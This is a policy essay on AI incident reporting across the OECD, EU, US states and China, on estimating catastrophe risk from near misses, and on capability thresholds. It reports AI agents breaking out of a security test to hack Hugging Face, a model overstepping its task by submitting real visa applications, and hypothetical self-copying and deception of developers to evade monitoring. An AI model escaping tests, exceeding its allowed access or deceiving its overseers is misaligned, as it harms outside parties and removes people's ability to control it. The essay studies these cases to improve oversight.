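Most of the fields that bear on catastrophic risk are optional. A reader who had only the mandatory fields would learn that somebody misused an AI system and caused some economic harm, plus whatever the submitter chose to include in the description.

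The autonomy field allows only one answer, and "medium" is a compromise. The OECD's grades depend on whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. In this attack, people approved a few important steps, which suggests the low grade, but nobody approved the thousands of small steps in between, which suggests the high one. American and Chinese officials could in good faith choose different grades for the same attack.

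There is no field for the attacker either. This makes the reports less useful for studying which groups make attempts, but it could help diplomatically, because the two governments could agree on every ticked box without agreeing on who was responsible. A record of what the AI did would still be useful to both.

### What the law now requires

When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has too. The OECD had hoped to establish a common reporting format before governments adopted separate rules.

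| Rule | What companies must report | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Yes | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | Usually | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, the police or another suitable authority |
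| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | Usually, much as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Illegal content | No | Promptly, with no fixed limit | The relevant authorities |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules (2025) | Cybersecurity incidents that officials would grade "relatively major" or worse, with or without AI | Yes | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator | Sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure; provincial cyberspace offices for most other operators |

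The EU's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's, because the OECD aligned its own with the EU's proposal. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, along with a reporting template. Under the draft, indirect harm counts, as when a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because an AI system misread a scan. But few companies are likely to file such reports soon, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate template in the EU's code of practice. It requires a chain of events and a root-cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), and the OECD form has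 no separate field for either.

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and loss of control has a similar condition. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require a report if someone copies a leading model's weights without authorisation and nobody is hurt, so California will supply less data on such thefts than the GCSP essay suggests.

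New York's final text, which the governor signed in March 2026, adopts some of California's key definitions but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials will get information sooner, but it will probably be less accurate. A developer can report within three days that an agent broke out of a test environment, but may need weeks to find out why.

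China's deadlines are the shortest by far, but its rules were not written for catastrophic AI risk. The 2023 rules concern content, and the 2025 rules grade incidents by measures such as financial loss or the number of people whose data leaked. For example, a leak affecting more than a million people is "relatively major". A Chinese laboratory whose agent escaped a test environment without causing damage would probably have no duty to report it under either set of rules.

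None of the five rules in the table would clearly have required Anthropic to report the espionage campaign, even if all had been in force at the time. The campaign killed nobody, Claude Code is not by default a high-risk system under the EU Act, and Anthropic doesn't operate a network in China.

### Events that some rules miss

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did notify the EU (GovAI 2026, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*). A count of escapes based on official reports would therefore include this one in the EU but not in California, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI has itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez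 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The US government has since defined such events without reference to harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if no outsider is affected. The agencies define a near miss separately, as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

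Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The case looks like a control incident under the federal definition but is at most a hazard under the OECD's.

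The espionage campaign, by contrast, is an incident for the OECD because it caused harm, but it is not a control incident, because people directed the agent and the agencies exclude actions that an adversary instructs. An American list of control incidents and an OECD list of AI incidents could each have a hundred entries and share only a few. For the risk chain, the American list would provide more evidence about loss of control and the OECD list more about misuse, so adding them together would be a mistake.

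GovAI recommends that governments make near-miss reports compulsory and cover events during training, testing and internal use. Reports would then include the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. I think this is the right approach for estimating catastrophic risk, because harmless failures are far more common than disasters. Such a broad requirement could also produce more trivial reports than officials can handle. They would need a severity scale to sort the reports, but the American agencies have left common severity scores to future work and for now advise each organisation to set its own.

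Even a very broad reporting duty on frontier developers would miss some events. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a criminal ran such a worm on stolen computers, the model's developer might never know. The first reports would come from victims, so the OECD was wise to design a form that anyone can submit.

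### How far the OECD form has spread

None of the rules in the table adopts the OECD form. The EU comes closest, since its definitions overlap with the OECD's and the Commission said its draft guidance sought alignment with the OECD's framework. SB 53 requires only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Of these, the OECD form requires only the description. It makes the date optional and has no field for internal use. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's regulator can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, which would give Washington a way to set a national format. Hoefer writes that the White House has put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a federal reporting process. The result isn't known yet.

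The OECD encouraged national authorities to test its form and planned to open its own monitor to submissions. At a conference in January, the OECD (2026) still described the monitor as drawing on mainstream media. There is no public sign of a national pilot or a revised version of the 29 fields in 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* reports that the Hiroshima reporting framework, a template on which AI companies describe how they manage risk, has reached version 2.0. That framework covers companies' practices rather than individual incidents.

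California's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents under SB 53 is due on 1 January 2027. The law calls for anonymised and aggregated information, so foreign governments can't match the summary's entries with their own. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says the state still needs to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents.

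Each state could keep its own form and share records by exporting a common core: the OECD's seven mandatory fields plus the dates of occurrence and discovery, the country, the system and version, its level of autonomy, deaths and losses, and any safeguard that stopped the event. Companies that investigate incidents properly already have most of this information.

Companies may not want to hand over a candid report, which Hoefer points out is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fear of penalties discourages reports. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reporting, but a safe harbour in California can't protect them from a rival state's intelligence service. The OECD has an optional field for the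 steps needed to reproduce an incident, which in the espionage case would amount to instructions for misusing the model. Governments could leave that field and the developer's name out of the version they exchange, though duplicate reports would then be harder to spot.

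## What shared incident records can say about the chance of catastrophe

Even if State A and State B filled in the same form and exchanged every report, the reports alone would not give them a yearly chance of catastrophe. They would have to work out the number of real events from the reports, convert that number into a rate, and use the rate to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Each step requires facts that incident forms mostly leave out.

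### From reports to a count

Suppose two states each have 50 serious AI events in one year. State A has a strict reporting law and records 40 of them, while State B relies on volunteers and records 10. The records would make AI look four times as dangerous in State A, though both states had the same number of events.

Modest differences in reporting can produce a gap like this. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel with six stages. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and disclose it. A database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If about 96% of A's events and 76% of B's get through each stage, A ends up with 40 reports and B with 10. Dramatic events with English-speaking victims get through most easily. Governments often suppress terrorism cases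 for security reasons, although these are among the cases that matter most for catastrophic risk.

Epidemiologists can partly correct for unreported events when two lists cover the same events, using a method called capture-recapture. Suppose insurers in State B keep their own list of 20 events, and four of these are also among the 10 official reports. The insurers then recorded 40% of the officially reported events. If they recorded 40% of all events, State B had about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. This assumes that the two lists are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Both lists probably favour dramatic cases, so they would overlap more than independent lists would, making the estimate too low.

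Incident counts based on news stories can differ widely from counts based on mandatory reports, as they do for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news stories. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the regulator recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper also sorts each month into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

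### What the OECD monitor counts

The OECD's monitor of press reports adds a different kind of error because it uses language models to select its entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a model labels each news article about an event, and the event gets the most common label.

In May 2026 the press reported that the United States and China were considering regular talks on AI risks. The OECD's entry on this news, *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026), classes it as an AI hazard. Of the 51 articles attached to the entry, 27 are labelled "hazard" and 24 "complementary information", so labelling two of the hazard articles differently would have reversed the result. The Wall Street Journal's story is labelled a hazard, while a story with almost the same headline on the Indian site Mint is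 labelled complementary information.

Newer models would probably label articles more consistently, but they would still apply a definition that covers anything that "could plausibly lead" to harm. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* logged as hazards both Elon Musk's warning about human extinction and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes. An analyst who used the hazard count to measure danger would count diplomacy meant to reduce the risk as an increase in it.

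One event can also produce many entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

These problems are relevant to the claim in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that documented AI risk incidents rose from about 400 to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. The report's co-leads, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, worked with experts from many countries. A footnote attributes the incident figures to the OECD monitor, cited through an index of AI governance.

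The 2024 figure seems inconsistent with the monitor's own records. In mid-2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 incidents and hazards there across all years. If 7,900 were from 2024, only about 6,600 would remain for every other year, including all of 2025. Yet the monitor adds between 10 and 30 entries a day (the OECD gives both figures on the same page), or about 3,650 to 11,000 a year. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, which may explain the mismatch. The chart may also have counted something else, such as articles.

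A count drawn from media reports measures coverage. It rises when AI does more harm, but also when more people use AI, when editors want more stories about it, or when the OECD changes its software. The OECD calls its monitor a "media discourse monitor", and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) presents the results as patterns of media coverage. Other trackers give very different totals. The AI Risk Repository counted 370 incidents in 2025, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). At even 10 entries a day, the OECD monitor would collect about ten times as many in a year.

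The OECD also reports incidents as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk in January, described this share as stable, and by December the OECD said it had fallen. Dividing by AI news removes some of the effect of editors' changing interest in AI, but it doesn't account for how much AI is used. If newspapers doubled their AI coverage by running more stories about chip prices, the share would halve without AI becoming any safer.

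Forecasts built on such counts have the same problem. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) extended the monitor's figures to 2030 and projected about 1,000 incidents a month in its average case and more than 2,500 in its worst. The monitor already logs about 900 entries a month, or 30 a day, but that figure isn't comparable with the forecast because the OECD changed its method in November 2024, a month after the forecast's data ended. The current count therefore isn't evidence that AI harm is years ahead of the forecast.

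### From a count to a rate

Calculating the rate of incidents requires knowing how much AI use they came from. In the chatbot study, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations that went badly therefore rose by two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

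Few companies publish the data needed to estimate harm per use. Abraham and colleagues took OpenAI's statement that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent and applied it to every chatbot. They then gave a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per use fell, a 10% chance that harm per use was rising, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive. For deepfakes, they had no usage figures, so they used the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

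The risk of deliberate misuse is even harder to judge from incident records. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on AI-assisted cyberattacks, they couldn't classify the trend, because attackers disclose nothing and failed attacks go unreported. Such gaps may not matter much for ordinary crime, since police can often count successful crimes directly. But nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with AI, so an analyst has to estimate both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, then multiply the two.

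### What quiet years rule out

The lack of any AI catastrophe so far is also evidence, but the rule of three shows that this evidence is weak. If catastrophes occur independently at a constant yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, or r ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, n years without a catastrophe would have less than a 5% chance, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the yearly rate.

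| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the yearly rate | The same bound as a yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 300 | 0.01 (State A's estimate) | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 (State B's estimate) | 0.01% |

Three years without a catastrophe rule out almost no estimates of the risk. They can't settle whether estimate A or B is right either, because years without a catastrophe are likely under both. Someone who began evenly split between the two and then saw ten such years should still give A a 47.5% chance of being right.

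The years also have to be comparable, and for AI they aren't. If the rate has doubled every year, three years without an incident put this year's rate below about 1.7, a weaker bound than the table gives. Policy changes cause a similar problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that if states restrict the development of advanced AI and few incidents follow, this would be weak evidence that unrestricted development would be safe. It also warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose.

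### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has few disasters to learn from, so it studies precursors, events that complete part of the path to a disaster. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

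Operators have to report certain events to the NRC, whose staff put the worrying ones through a computer model of the plant. They set whatever failed in the event as failed in the model, leave everything else at its normal chance of failing, and calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was, which is called the conditional core damage probability. For dormant faults, such as a broken pump that wasn't needed while it was broken, staff calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

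The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally classifies an event as a precursor if it carries at least a one in a million chance of core damage. The threshold is one in 10,000 for an "important" precursor and one in 1,000 for a "significant" one. A later NRC report listed the 2002 case at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as the most recent significant precursor.

The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 reports for 2024, of which staff screened out 141 immediately. Staff identified ten precursors that year. In one, a leak had affected an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York for 195 days. In another, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power and shut down, with a core damage probability of four in a million. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana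 had a higher probability, six in a million, but didn't count as a precursor because the threshold for sudden events varies by plant and Waterford's was 18 in a million. So even this programme's count of precursors depends partly on where the regulator sets the thresholds.

The NRC therefore also adds up the probabilities and averages them across plants to get a yearly index of risk. Hunter reports that only two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total.

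The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* notes that only 262 of the 63,005 events evaluated for 1969 to 2005 exceeded the threshold of one in a million. Leaving out the rest probably matters less than their number suggests. Even if every excluded event had been just below the threshold, together they would have added less than 0.063, while the three worst precursors each exceeded 0.1.

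That reasoning works only if the plant models are right. A model can't assign a probability to a kind of failure that its builders left out, so an event that looks harmless in the model may not be. Estimates of next year's risk based on last year's precursors can also be too high, because operators usually repair what failed. The NRC discussed sources of both underestimation and overestimation in its report on events from 1980 and 1981.

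### The same sum for AI

Suppose States A and B agree that two AI near misses happened last year. If State A thinks each had a 0.001 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the two incidents add 0.002 to its estimate of the yearly rate, while they add only 0.00002 to State B's estimate if it puts the chance at 0.00001. The states can agree on every recorded fact and still differ a hundredfold because they disagree about how likely a near miss is to become a catastrophe.

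Small disagreements about individual safeguards can produce large disagreements about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent copied itself to an outside server before its developer stopped it, and three more safeguards would have had to fail before a catastrophe. State A gives each safeguard a one in ten chance of failing, so it puts the chance that all three fail at one in 1,000. State B gives each about a one in fifty chance, so its estimate is about one in 125,000, even though the two states differ only fivefold on each safeguard. Both also assume that the safeguards fail independently, which would be wrong if, for example, two of them relied on the same AI model to spot trouble.

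NRC analysts can draw on decades of data about how often pumps and generators fail, but AI analysts have very little comparable data, and the systems they study change every few months. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". As an early step towards precursor analysis, it cites 2024 work by Simon Mylius, who used language models to suggest causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

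The recent statistical models built on incident data don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Mengesha and colleagues classify trends in particular harms and advise analysts to give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A and B are right at that limit. Abraham and colleagues conclude that current reporting can't establish exact likelihoods, and that experts should use the data to judge which phase a harm has reached.

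Still, a disagreement about a particular safeguard is easier to resolve than one about the chance of catastrophe, because people can test safeguards. If a developer staged 300 escapes and its monitoring caught all of them, the rule of three would put the chance of a miss below about 1%. That would be strong evidence against State A's estimate of one in ten, at least for escapes like the staged ones.

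The sum has two other weaknesses. It leaves out any catastrophe that would arrive without a near miss, such as a plot that nobody detects until it succeeds. It also makes states that report carefully look more dangerous, because a state that records only one in five of its near misses will, other things equal, calculate a fifth of the risk it would if it recorded them all.

### What the records would have to include

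The NRC's experience suggests that states should take the most care with the few worst near misses, since these are likely to account for most of the total. The records would need to cover both those events and the use of AI around them.

| What to record | Step it supports | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| An event number that both states use | Count | Analysts can remove duplicates and compare lists |
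| Who discovered the event, and how | Count | An event found by luck suggests that others went unnoticed |
| How many reports officials screened out, and by what rule | Count | A change of rule can look like a change in risk |
| Amount of use, such as hours of agent activity, in a separate quarterly return | Rate | It supplies the denominator |
| Attempts at misuse that safeguards blocked | Rate | Failed attempts otherwise disappear |
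| When the weakness began, when someone found it and when it ended | Probability | A monitor that is down for 195 days is worse than one that is down for an hour |
| Which safeguards failed, which held and which never came into play | Probability | Analysts need to know what still stood in the way |
| What else would have had to go wrong | Probability | It sets out the path to a catastrophe |
| Versions of the model and safeguards, and any later changes | Probability | Old events may say little about new systems |
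| Each state's conditional probability, with a range and reasons | Probability | It shows where the states disagree |

Perset and colleagues' 29 criteria include dedicated fields for only a little of this information, mainly the date of first occurrence and the system's version.

The row on safeguards would be the most useful and probably the hardest to exchange, because a list of safeguards that worked also shows an attacker what to defeat. States could report the type of safeguard, such as "automated monitor" or "human review", and how often it failed in tests, while keeping its workings secret. The other state could then calculate its own conditional probability, if it believed the test results.

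## Agreeing on levels of AI capability

An analyst judging how close last year's near misses came to catastrophe has to know what the AI systems involved could do, and whether this year's systems can do more. A common scale of capability would help with both. Several scales exist, but they measure different things and none gives a probability of catastrophe.

### How to build a scale

People who build a capability scale first choose a dimension, such as how much of a network intrusion a model can carry out by itself. They describe the levels from easiest to hardest and attach tests to them, so that ratings don't rest on opinion alone. Then they rate systems, and must update the ratings as the systems improve.

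The OECD did most of this for its AI Capability Indicators, which it released in beta in June 2025. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped build nine scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Each scale covers one human ability, because the OECD mainly wanted to help governments plan for changes in work and education. Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, while a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

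Attaching tests to the levels was difficult. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity lack formal tests, so experts used their judgement for those. They also estimated where the upper levels should lie on scales without solid measurements.

The ratings describe the most advanced AI of November 2024. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* also explains why systems were not rated higher.

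| Scale | Rating (1 to 5) | What held systems back |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning and invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception and no sense of identity |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models were too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models stayed close to existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
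| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No step-by-step learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects themselves |
| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at multi-step tasks and at working with people |

No single system earned all nine ratings. AlphaZero, a 2017 Google program that plays board games, earned the 3 for creativity, while the OECD put language models at 2. Older software that follows explicit rules earned the 2 for problem solving, where the OECD's *From PISA to AI* put language models at only 1. Rating the best system in each area is a reasonable way to describe the state of the art, but an attacker uses a particular model, so a risk analyst needs ratings for individual models.

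The OECD also describes its rating rule in two ways. According to its chapter on method, a system at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, but according to its overview, the system needs to reproduce only most of them. Language models reached level 3 for language under the looser rule, despite inventing facts, and would presumably have stayed at level 2 under the stricter one. Two governments using the same scale and the same test results could therefore rate the same system one level apart.

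Reviewers pointed out other limits. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Several abilities overlap, and the scales don't properly account for groups of AI agents working together. The levels also don't match across scales. For example, systems should stop inventing facts at level 5 on the knowledge scale but start to evaluate their own knowledge critically at level 3 on the metacognition scale, although these are largely the same problem.

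### Two-year-old ratings

The OECD planned its first update of the indicators for the beginning of 2026, but there is no public sign of new ratings. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper from February 2026, still used the late-2024 ratings (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, from about the same time, lists updating the indicators as a priority for the year and still calls them a beta version. Since the beta release, the OECD has also published a technical volume, which it says includes a draft scale for consciousness that it had left out of the beta. In May 2026 it released *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares AI's levels with what different occupations require.

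The OECD's ratings are two years old, and a diplomat who relied on them today would badly underestimate current AI. They take into account no language model newer than a preview of OpenAI's o1. By November 2025, the World Internet Conference was describing large models as on a par with human experts at reasoning in mathematics and programming.

The level descriptions have aged much better than the ratings. The OECD tied the descriptions to human abilities partly because those abilities change slowly. States could fix the descriptions in an agreement and ask a technical body to redo the ratings every few months.

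### Scales of danger

AI companies instead use levels to judge whether a model could help cause severe harm and, if so, which safeguards it needs. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act to these frameworks.

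The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The death toll in that definition is close to State A's threshold for a catastrophe (1,000 deaths) and far below State B's (100,000).

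Anthropic originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It revised the thresholds often. In March 2025, it added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 24 February, is mostly about risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review, with notes on the old levels in an appendix. If one company finds a fixed set of levels hard to maintain, dozens of governments probably will too.

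Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework in July 2025 with yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. The framework calls for testing models for extreme-risk capabilities before release, according to the GCSP essay.

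The OECD's scales and these thresholds can give very different impressions of the same technology. In June 2025 the OECD said that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales". A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and rated it High for biological risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

Both could be right, because they put the burden of proof in opposite places. The OECD raises a rating only when AI performs consistently and reliably, while a cautious company treats a model as dangerous as soon as the company can't show that it isn't. The company's approach makes more sense for misuse, since an attacker can often try again after nine failures, whereas an employer would soon stop using an AI accountant that got nine out of ten tax returns wrong.

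### The same model on five scales

Cyber capability is a good domain for comparing the scales, because most of the frameworks cover it in some way.

| Framework | What it asks about cyber capability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: can the model remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets? Critical: can it find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help? |
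| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One level: does the model help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm? |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–2025) | No formal threshold, but cyber operations were on a list of capabilities to investigate |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | A yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk |
| OECD, June 2025 | No cyber scale; problem solving comes closest |

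OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level match fairly well. A model that could break into ordinary companies by itself, thousands of times, would probably reach both. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google DeepMind. It also differs from the Chinese red line, because Critical triggers a demand for safeguards, while a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept.

The frameworks also base their levels on different things. OpenAI's levels mostly describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's level refers to expected harm, which also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves. If State B used the harm-based level to estimate an attack's chance of success, then multiplied by the chance that defences fail, it would count the defences twice and understate the risk.

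Models have moved up these scales quickly since 2025. None of the leading models that the Shanghai laboratory tested for its July 2025 report crossed its yellow line for cyber offence. Axios reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which contestants break into practice systems to find hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as if every new model might be High. It rated several models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 2026 announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a newer one.

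"Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached", but the two are easily confused. The headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) uses the stronger wording. The same article reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning to strengthen safeguards, and that it is rewriting its whole framework. A foreign ministry that copied OpenAI's 2025 definitions into a draft agreement might soon find that OpenAI no longer used them.

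OpenAI also uses more than one list of dangers. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four risks that the EU's code of practice names: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Cyber and biological risks are on both lists, so states could start with those. Cyber is probably the easier of the two, because testers can safely let a model carry out a full attack on a practice network but can't safely let it finish making a pathogen.

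### Counting operations instead

Governments can avoid most of these arguments by counting the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Belfield explained in 2024 that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, but they know roughly how much computing power they will use before they start. A government can therefore ask for notice and safety tests in advance.

A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used this figure, and California's SB 53 uses it to define frontier models. According to the GCSP essay, South Korea's rules use roughly 10²⁶ as a reference point, a Chinese standards framework uses a similar figure, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress aims for a comparable one. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about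 2 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold and below the others.

A fixed marker becomes less reliable over time, though. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, then two years after a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, developers could match it with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. The new model would be just as dangerous but would fall well below the marker. Developers also now get better results by letting a model reason for longer after training, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

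The marker can also become too broad. Belfield considered a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations possible by 2030, 2,000 times the usual marker of 10²⁶. By then, the marker might cover many unexceptional models.

The GCSP essay describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group for an international band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with evidence that a model's capabilities go well beyond the previous state of the art. States would review the band as algorithms improve. This would be a decent rule for deciding which models to test first, but it wouldn't establish what those models can do.

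### The Seoul pledge and what became of it

Governments came closest to agreeing on common danger levels at the Seoul summit. In a ministerial statement of 22 May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to identify thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without appropriate mitigation, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks.

The signatories included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. China took part in the talks but didn't sign. The ministers' examples included a model that meaningfully helps terrorists develop chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They gave no numbers and didn't say how they would decide whether a risk was severe.

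A day earlier, 16 companies had promised to publish their own frameworks, including thresholds for intolerable risks, by the time of the French summit. Most of the leading companies did, but the governments produced no common thresholds. In Paris in February 2025, France steered the agenda towards investment, jobs and the environment, and the final declaration contained no thresholds. China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on access to AI and its use in development.

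The international network of AI safety institutes could have taken on the job of agreeing on capability levels. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It has concentrated instead on how to test models, and in December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". In November 2025, the World Internet Conference reported that only a limited number of countries were exploring joint tests for the most sensitive risks, and that the world still had no common red lines.

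The pledge probably failed more for political reasons than technical ones. Companies wrote usable thresholds in under a year with the same limited evidence. But a company can revise its own thresholds whenever it likes, while a government that signs an international threshold may have to act on it, possibly against its own industry.

### Why a level is not a probability

Levels rank systems, but the steps between them needn't be equal. A level 4 system is more capable than a level 2 system, but not necessarily twice as capable or twice as dangerous. For the same reason, averaging the OECD's nine ratings to give AI an overall level of 2.4 would be meaningless.

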